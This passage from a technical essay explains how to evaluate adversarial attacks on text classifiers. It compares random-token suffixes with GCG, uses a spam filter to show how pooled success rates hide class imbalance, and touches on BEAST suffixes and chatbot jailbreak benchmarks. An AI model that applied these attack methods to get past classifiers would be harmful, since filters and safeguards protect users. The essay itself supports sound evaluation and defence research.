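The format of the other tasks could have a similar effect. In the 2025 version of WordLength, the added tokens come directly after the second word. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore them, but a model trained only on clean examples has had no practice doing so. If it treats the tokens as part of the second word, that word looks longer, and the model becomes more likely to answer "second". The same mistake on PasswordMatch makes two identical passwords look different, so "denied" becomes more likely.

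On Helpful and Harmless, the suffix comes after the second conversation, so gibberish there could make the second chatbot look worse, which favours "first". In one published example of how an attack might use this, the correct answer was that the second conversation was more harmless, and the BEAST attack added text after it that included "They say you're too moronic". BEAST builds a suffix from tokens that a language model suggests.

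| Task | Label that random tokens might favour | Class they would then flip most |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | spam | legitimate |
| PasswordMatch | denied | matching passwords |
| WordLength | second | first word longer, or equal length |
| Helpful, Harmless | first | second conversation better |
| IMDB | no clear prediction | no clear prediction |

These predictions are untested, and a large model may ignore the suffix or respond to it in some other way. But if an association is strong, random tokens will flip nearly all of one class and almost none of the other, so the pooled rate will be close to the flipped class's share of the test set.

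The association could also differ between the two versions of the paper, because the team changed the prompts. In 2024 the WordLength prompt had a sentence of instructions between the second word and the suffix, so the model was less likely to confuse the two. For PasswordMatch, the 2024 attack could replace the user's password. That makes sense when the passwords differ, because the model should still refuse a random replacement. But if the attack also replaced a matching password, "denied" would become the correct answer, and a model that gave it would count as fooled. The 2025 version avoids this by only adding tokens after the password.

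### Training on random tokens and testing with GCG

Training on random-token attacks protected mainly the larger models against GCG in 2024, but mainly the smaller ones in 2025. In 2024, GCG's success rate on the reported task fell below 25% after four rounds of training for models with more than 100 million parameters. For smaller models, it was still near 70% or higher after ten rounds.

In the 2024 post, Howe and colleagues suggested that larger models learn an abstract rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look "fishy". In 2025, they guessed instead that small models only had to get used to unexpected suffixes, while larger ones would need to train on more sophisticated attacks.

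Several parts of the experiment changed between the versions, and any of them could have contributed to the different result.

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples before adversarial training | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Rounds of adversarial training | the same for every size | up to 250 for the smallest model, 5 for the largest |
| GCG rounds in the test | 10 | 128 |
| Position of the added tokens | normally at the very end | before a final "Answer:" |

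The number of training rounds is probably the most important change. The 2025 team wanted to spend similar amounts of compute on every model, so the small ones trained for far more rounds. Each round produced 200 new attacked examples, for a total of 50,000 for the smallest model and 1,000 for the largest. A small model could therefore benefit more in total even if it learned less from each example.

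The stronger attack could also matter. After ten rounds, about a third of GCG's suffix may still be arbitrary starting tokens, so a model that has learned to handle random suffixes has an advantage. After 128 rounds, the attack has probably replaced almost all of those tokens. Larger models that resisted the weaker attack in 2024 might have failed against the stronger one.

A model that has learned only to ignore the last few tokens should fail when the attacker puts the adversarial tokens elsewhere. In 2025 the team trained models on GCG suffixes and then inserted GCG tokens 90% of the way through each text. The protection carried over on spam, even for the smallest models, but not for the smallest Qwen2.5 model on the harder Harmless task. At least on spam, the models must have learned more than to ignore a fixed position, although they were not trained on random tokens in this experiment.

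Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the model learns to link odd suffixes with one label. If random tokens initially push emails towards "spam", the attack will succeed mostly on legitimate emails, which then enter the next round of training with their correct label. The 2025 procedure draws up to 80% of each round's examples from the attacked texts and, from the fourth round, favours those on which the model does badly. At that 80% maximum, if 90% of the selected attacked texts were legitimate and the clean ones were evenly split, 82% of the round's examples would be legitimate.

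Adversarial training could thus create class imbalance from a balanced dataset. By Bayes' rule, an 82:18 split adds about 1.5 to the log-odds of "legitimate". The model might also learn to associate odd suffixes with "legitimate", because most texts with such a suffix would have that label. Random tokens would then start to flip spam to "legitimate" instead, and later rounds would contain more attacked spam. Over many rounds, the association between suffixes and "legitimate" could fade as suffixes appeared with both labels.

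In the 2025 experiment, the smallest models might have had enough rounds for this to happen, while the largest had only five. Their GCG results could then differ because they were at different stages of unlearning the same link, rather than because some sizes learn a defence better. The class balance of the attacked examples in each round would show whether this process occurs. The link is a plausible cause if legitimate emails dominate the early rounds and spam catches up later, but probably not if the two classes are equally common from the start.

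## How to read and report robustness figures when classes differ

A pooled attack success rate is a weighted average of the class-wise rates. Count *C* (correct before the attack) and *F* (flipped) separately for each class, and let *A* = *F* / *C* be the class-wise rate. With two classes,

pooled rate = (*F*₁ + *F*₂) / (*C*₁ + *C*₂) = *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂,

where *w*₁ = *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂) and *w*₂ = *C*₂ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂). Each weight is the class's share of the correctly classified texts. It differs from the class's share of the test set whenever the classifier is more accurate on one class than on the other.

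### A thousand emails

Suppose a test set contains 900 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails. A filter correctly classifies 99% of the legitimate emails and 60% of the spam. An attack then flips 5% of the correct predictions on legitimate emails and 80% of those on spam.

| | Legitimate | Spam | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails in the test set | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct before the attack | 891 | 60 | 951 |
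| Flipped by the attack | 44.55 | 48 | 92.55 |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 80% | 9.7% |
| Robust accuracy | 94.1% | 12% | 85.8% |

(No attack flips 44.55 emails. The number is an average over repeated tests.)

The pooled rate is 9.7%, and the plain average of the two class rates is 42.5%. Both are correct, but neither is close to the rate in either class. A reader who sees only 9.7% and 85.8% would probably think the filter is fairly robust, although it catches only 12 of the 100 spam emails under attack.

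The attack success rate excludes the 40 spam emails that the filter had already missed, so spam gets a weight of 6.3% instead of 10%. If the filter had caught only 10 of the 100 spam emails, and the attack still flipped 80% of those 10, the pooled rate would fall to 5.8%. The filter would look more robust even though it had become nearly useless against spam.

The pooled rate can even rank two filters in the wrong order. Suppose a second filter does as well as the first on clean legitimate email but catches only 20 of the spam emails. The attack flips 6% of its correct predictions on legitimate email and 85% on spam, both higher than the first filter's rates. Yet its pooled rate is 7.7%, lower than the first filter's 9.7%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every group reverses in the total because the groups are weighted differently in each total. Robust accuracy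 ranks the two filters correctly here, but makes them look almost equal, at 85.8% for the first and 84.1% for the second.

In the extreme case, a filter labels every email "legitimate". No attack can change its output, so its pooled success rate is zero. Its robust accuracy is 90%, higher than the working filter's 85.8%. Its success rate on spam is undefined (0 divided by 0), and software that silently skips undefined values would also report a class-averaged success rate of zero.

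*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the same limit for certified robustness, a proven distance within which no change to an input can alter the prediction. As the decision threshold moves in favour of one class, that class's certified distance grows without bound while accuracy on the other class falls to zero. The experiments use images and malware, but the argument applies to any classifier with an adjustable threshold.

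### The mix of classes can decide which attack wins

In the constructed example where label bias let random tokens overtake a weak gradient attack, the random attack flipped 82.3% of spam and 0.04% of legitimate email. The gradient attack flipped 57.9% and 3.6%. Random tokens therefore lead by 24.4 points on spam and trail by 3.56 points on legitimate email. The pooled rates are equal when spam's share of the correctly classified emails is

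3.56 / (24.4 + 3.56) = 12.7%.

| Spam's share of correctly classified emails | Random tokens | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 12.7% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 41% | 31% |

The filter and the attacks are the same in every row. An evaluator who tests on a day's incoming mail, 95% of it legitimate, would conclude that gradients make an attack more effective, while a colleague with a balanced test set would conclude the opposite. Both measurements would be correct, but the colleague might look for a fault in the gradient attack.

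Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why more data would not settle such a disagreement. They study attacks that make chatbots answer harmful requests, and treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, the distribution the targets are drawn from, and the attack conditions, including the number of tries. Two success rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are. For a classifier, the class mix is part of the distribution of targets, so success rates on test sets with different mixes estimate different quantities, however large the test sets are.

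If one attack on a filter succeeds more often than another in both classes, it ranks higher under any class mix, because the overall rates of both attacks use the same class weights. Readers can therefore use class-wise rates to check quickly whether a ranking will hold when the mix changes.

### Which error does the attacker want?

A spammer wants the filter to accept spam and gains nothing if it blocks legitimate email. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that many practical classifiers face attackers who try to cause only one kind of error, and give malware detection, hate speech removal and insurance claim screening as examples.

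For a claim about security, the relevant figure in the thousand-email example is therefore 80%. The 5% measures reliability, or how well the filter handles legitimate email that contains odd text, such as a tracking code or a garbled signature. Adding the two kinds of flip together can count errors that no spammer wants as successes for the attack. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, the link between the "unknown" token and spam made it easier to get legitimate email classified as spam, which doesn't help a spammer get spam delivered.

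Reliability on legitimate email still matters, and may matter more to the inbox's owner than catching spam. *Adversarial classification* (2018) notes that blocking a legitimate email is typically worse than letting spam through. In its simulation of a spammer who alters only spam, a filter that ignored the attacker missed much of the altered spam but stayed just as accurate on legitimate email, which the spammer had not touched. A defence that penalises misclassifying legitimate email more heavily will block less of it and let more spam through, so a success rate for spam alone could make a good trade-off look like a failure. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, similarly recommend that chatbot evaluators always measure safety together with overrefusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests.

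The two directions also call for different measures. A spammer can keep trying until something works, so the right measure for spam is the attacker's success rate after many tries. A legitimate email is garbled by accident rather than by repeated attempts, so the right measure is average accuracy over altered versions. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) report both kinds of measure in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*. They added typos to film reviews, made at least 100 altered versions of each one, and tested a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. Without typos, it was 95.3% accurate. At the lowest level of typos, it classified 90.1% of the altered versions correctly on average, which is the relevant figure for an ordinary user who types carelessly. Only 35.5% of the reviews were classified correctly in every version, which is the relevant figure for a persistent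 attacker.

For random suffixes, an evaluator can get both figures from one run by recording the result after the first draw and again at the end of the budget.

Pooling the classes is reasonable when both errors are equally bad, or when different attackers may want different errors. For example, a film studio may want bad reviews classified as good, and a rival may want the opposite. Pooling also suits a study of how robustness changes with model size, like that of Howe and colleagues, which assumes no particular attacker and requires a number that can be plotted for dozens of models. The pooled rate also has less sampling error than the rate for a small class.

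The way an attack adds its tokens can make one direction of label change more useful to an attacker. On the helpfulness task, the suffix follows the second conversation, and someone who controls that conversation would gain only from the answer "second". Reporting the class-wise rates next to the pooled rate adds only two numbers and lets readers choose which to use.

### Counts, clean accuracy and budgets

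If random tokens do nearly as well as GCG on a filter, an evaluator who wants to know why should start with the checks that take the least work, because they can make the others unnecessary.

Reading or reporting robustness figures starts with the number of training and test examples in each class and the clean accuracy for each class, none of which requires running an attack. A filter with 99% accuracy on one class and 60% on the other already has small or negative margins on many texts in the weaker class. The test-set counts determine how much each class contributes to the pooled rate.

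Next, the evaluator runs both attacks and reports *F* and *C* for each class. From these and the class sizes, a reader can calculate every figure in the thousand-email table, the class average, and the pooled rate for any other class mix. Howe and colleagues published only pooled rates, so nobody can do this for their six tasks. It also helps to report how many texts both attacks flipped and how many only one flipped.

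If the attack rewrites a text instead of adding to it, someone should also check, for each class, that the original label is still correct for the altered texts. Annotators hired by Chen and colleagues judged only 20% to 31.5% of the altered texts from three common kinds of attack to be valid. Invalid texts can make classes appear to differ in robustness when they don't. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 30% of the texts in each class. In one class, 40% of the remaining alterations change the correct label, and the classifier correctly predicts the new one. If the evaluator counts every changed prediction as a success, the attack's success rate for that class will be 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 58%.

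When a simple attack scores close to a sophisticated one, a common reason is that their budgets were unequal. Beyer and colleagues advise fixing either the budget or the success rate when comparing attacks. They argue that if both differ, the comparison often means little unless one attack is better on every measure.

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier chatbot study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. The study's method sampled 392 responses to each request under different settings and could pick the most harmful, while GCG got one response. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

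One study tested a simple baseline on the chatbot Llama 2 7B by sending each of 160 requests unaltered, 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. In another study, the best of 17 sophisticated attacks reached 88% on the same model with about the same number of tries, although the two studies used different software to judge harmfulness. Repetition alone can evidently bring a baseline close to an optimised attack, with no class imbalance involved.

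A fair comparison of two attacks on a classifier gives both the same number of filter runs and the same rule for success. The random attack gets credit if any suffix it tries flips the email's label, so GCG should as well, even if its final suffix fails. The cap on tries must also be the same for both classes. A plot of success against the number of runs, with one line for each attack and class, shows whether a different budget would have changed the ranking.

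### Margin changes under random suffixes

If success rates still differ between the classes at equal budgets, the evaluator can use the first random suffix drawn for each text to estimate the average change in margin for each class. If margins fall by about the same amount in both classes, random tokens favour neither label, and the gap in success rates must come mainly from the margins before the attack or from how much the changes vary.

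Repeating the test with ordinary words instead of random tokens would show whether gibberish itself causes a shift. The film-review experiment, which used random words and fluent phrases, gives some reason to expect a difference.

A histogram of the changes for each class would show a small group of suffixes that move the margin much further than the rest, which an average can hide.

### Moving the threshold

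If label bias caused the gap between the classes, adding a constant to one label's score to cancel the bias should close most of the gap. The constant moves the filter's decision threshold, and the evaluator can recount the flips at the new threshold from the recorded margins of full-length attacks.

Evaluators can choose the constant using the filter's scores on inputs without content, such as a blank email. They can also choose the threshold at which clean accuracy is the same in both classes, as Pfrommer and colleagues do when they compare classifiers. Either way, they should set the constant on texts outside the test set.

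The two methods can give different constants. In the earlier example of two equally large classes with unequal spread, the classifier leaned towards the label of the more varied class but still made more errors on that class. Removing the lean would add to those errors, while equalising accuracy would strengthen the lean. If the two constants differ greatly, label bias does not fully describe how the classes differ.

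Adding a constant to a classifier's scores cannot remove an association between particular tokens and a label, because it also changes the scores of texts without those tokens. For example, random tokens might make two filters each misclassify 82% of spam and 0.04% of legitimate email. The first filter has a constant bias of 1 towards "legitimate", which gives it margins of 3 on spam and 5 on legitimate email. The second has a margin of 4 on every email, but random tokens shift its scores towards "legitimate" by 1 on average.

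| Cause of the gap | Constant needed on clean emails | Spam flipped afterwards | Legitimate email flipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | 1 towards "spam" | 4% | 4% |
| Token association | none | 82% | 0.04% |

The second filter looks perfectly balanced on clean emails, so there is nothing to correct. The evaluator could still add 1 to its "spam" score to equalise the attack's success rates on the two classes, but this would move the weakness to legitimate email. The filter would then have margins of 5 on clean spam and 3 on clean legitimate email. A different kind of suffix, whose effects vary as much but average zero, would flip 82% of legitimate email and almost no spam.

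Moving the threshold also changes which texts count toward the attack success rate. The filter may now catch spam it used to miss, but only by a small margin, so an attack can easily make it miss that spam again. The success rate on spam can therefore improve less than robust accuracy does, so the evaluator should recompute *C* and report both measures.

The new threshold is not necessarily better. In the Gaussian example with classes in a 90:10 ratio, a centred threshold would close the gap under attack but raise total error on that mix from 8.7% to 15.9%, because the original threshold suited the mix. The developers might still prefer the centred threshold if errors on the rare class are much more serious than errors on the common one.

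### Trying successful suffixes on other texts

The last check distinguishes suffixes that flipped an email by chance from those whose tokens work on a whole class. The evaluator takes the suffixes that flipped spam emails and appends each one to other correctly classified spam emails, then to legitimate ones. For comparison, the evaluator also appends new random suffixes to the same emails.

In the constructed example, every spam email has a margin of 3, and a new suffix succeeds 0.13% of the time. If a suffix's effect on one email were unrelated to its effect on others, a suffix that had worked once would still succeed only 0.13% of the time on the next email. If it instead flips 40% of other spam, it contains something that the filter associates with "legitimate", and it should also raise the margins of legitimate emails. A suffix that lowers the margin in both classes is more likely to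 be diluting or disrupting the text.

Single words can transfer well between texts. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) tested every word in a classifier's vocabulary on every text in a sample that the classifier had labelled correctly. They substituted the test word for each word of the text in turn and recorded whether any substitution changed the prediction. The BERT classifiers sorted news by topic and film reviews by sentiment.

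| Task | Texts flipped by at least 95% of words | Texts flipped by the top 0.1% of words |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 6.5% or more | 38.7% or more |
| Film reviews | 12.4% or more | 49.4% or more |

Almost any word could flip the classifier's prediction on some texts, and a few could flip it on a large share. Xu and colleagues did not require the replacement to keep the text's meaning. They also tried each word at every position in the text, so a single suffix in a fixed place would flip fewer texts. The exhaustive search took 197 hours of GPU time for news and 115 for reviews.

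If a word has already flipped many texts of one class, the faster search tries it early on other texts of that class. "Online", for instance, repeatedly changed the classifier's label from business news to technology news. The published table does not separate the results by class, but an evaluator could do so by counting each word's flips separately for each class. A word that flips 40% of spam and no legitimate email would have a pooled figure of 20% on a balanced set.

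Testing whether an adversarial suffix transfers to new texts requires texts that weren't used to choose the suffix. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* does this by choosing its triggers on a development set. Otherwise, success on the texts used to choose the suffix is wrongly counted as evidence of transfer, which matters a lot when a class has only a few dozen texts.

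### How certain is a rate from 60 emails?

In the thousand-email example, the success rate on spam rests on 48 flips in 60 emails. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. For an observed rate *p* in *n* texts, it runs between

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It behaves sensibly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, where the simpler "plus or minus two standard errors" can give impossible values.

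| | Flips | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 48 of 60 | 68% to 88% |
| Legitimate | 45 of 891 | 3.8% to 6.7% |
| Pooled | 93 of 951 | 8.1% to 11.8% |

The pooled rate has a fairly narrow interval, which could give a false sense of precision. A test set ten times larger would narrow the interval further, but the pooled rate would still average two very different rates.

Sixty emails are enough to show that spam is more vulnerable than legitimate email, since the intervals for the two classes are far apart, but they may be too few to rank two attacks. Suppose random tokens flip 48 of the 60 and GCG flips 42, with 40 emails flipped by both, eight by random tokens alone, and two by GCG alone. Only the ten emails on which the attacks differ help rank them. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time, so the lead of ten percentage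 points could easily be chance.

An attack success rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. If an attack fails on all 60 emails, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%.

Beyer and colleagues complain that published chatbot evaluations rarely include such intervals, although their test sets usually contain only 100 to 500 requests. For 75 successes in 150 attempts, a slightly more cautious method than Wilson's gives an interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. A class that makes up a tenth of such a test set might have 15 texts.

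These intervals account only for the random selection of texts. Differences between training runs and small changes to the attack add further uncertainty. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on the same chatbot with several reasonable choices of prompt format, token filter and numerical precision, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Howe and colleagues report the median, minimum and maximum over at least three training runs of their classifiers. This shows the variation between runs, but not how much uncertainty a small class adds.

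### Balanced test sets, reweighting and class averages

Deleting majority texts until the classes are equal is simple, but it discards data and does not fully balance the success rate. If the evaluator keeps 100 of the 900 legitimate emails, the filter correctly classifies about 99 of them and the same 60 spam emails as before. Spam then has a weight of 60 / 159, or 38%, in the pooled rate, which is 33.3% instead of the class average of 42.5%. The interval for legitimate email widens to roughly 2% to 11%, and the spam interval stays as wide as before.

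Reweighting achieves the same thing without deleting anything. For a target mix in which the classes have shares *q*₁ and *q*₂, and clean accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂,

pooled rate = (*q*₁*a*₁*A*₁ + *q*₂*a*₂*A*₂) / (*q*₁*a*₁ + *q*₂*a*₂).

Equal shares give 33.3% again, and a mix with 5% spam gives 7.3%. The formula assumes that only the proportions change. If next month's spam comes from a new campaign that is harder for the filter to detect, the old class-wise rates will not apply.

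A plain class average gives the small class equal weight, but it is noisier than the pooled rate. In the example, the margin of error is about 5 points for the 42.5% class average and 2 points for the 9.7% pooled rate, because half of the class average depends on just 60 emails. An average also can't show whether either class is weak, or which one, since rates of 5% and 80% have the same average as two rates of 42.5%.

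A balanced test set is most useful in an experiment on training imbalance. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), a study of image classifiers, uses one. The researchers trained on class ratios of 50:50, 40:60, 30:70 and 20:80 but kept the test set at 50:50, so a change in the results could not come from the test mix. They created the imbalance by deleting images from one class. At 20:80 the training set had 3,500 dogs and 875 cats, so the network saw a smaller number of cats as well as a smaller proportion. A further run with 875 of each would help separate the two effects, because it restores the balance without adding cats. The same design would work for spam, with both attacks run on every filter.

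The only way to reduce the uncertainty in the small class's results is to collect more texts from that class. To measure a success rate of about 80% to within 5 points, an evaluator needs around 246 correctly classified spam emails. At 60% clean accuracy, that means collecting 410 spam emails. If spam makes up a tenth of the mail, a random sample would have to contain 4,100 emails, so sampling each class separately and reweighting afterwards takes less work.

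The computation needed for attacks also limits sample size. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small test sets are useful because they let researchers with little computing power try ideas quickly, and that they are sufficient when the effect is large. The standard GCG settings for chatbots need 256,000 runs of the model for each request. Ten rounds on a spam filter need only 1,280 for each email, which makes larger samples more practical, but the evaluator can also reduce computation by attacking fewer texts in the larger class. Clean accuracy takes one run per email, so the weights can come from all 1,000 emails. Attacking all 60 correctly classified spam emails and a random 240 of the 891 legitimate ones would cut the number of attacks by two thirds. The interval for legitimate email would widen from about 4–7% to 3–9%, and the one for spam would not change.
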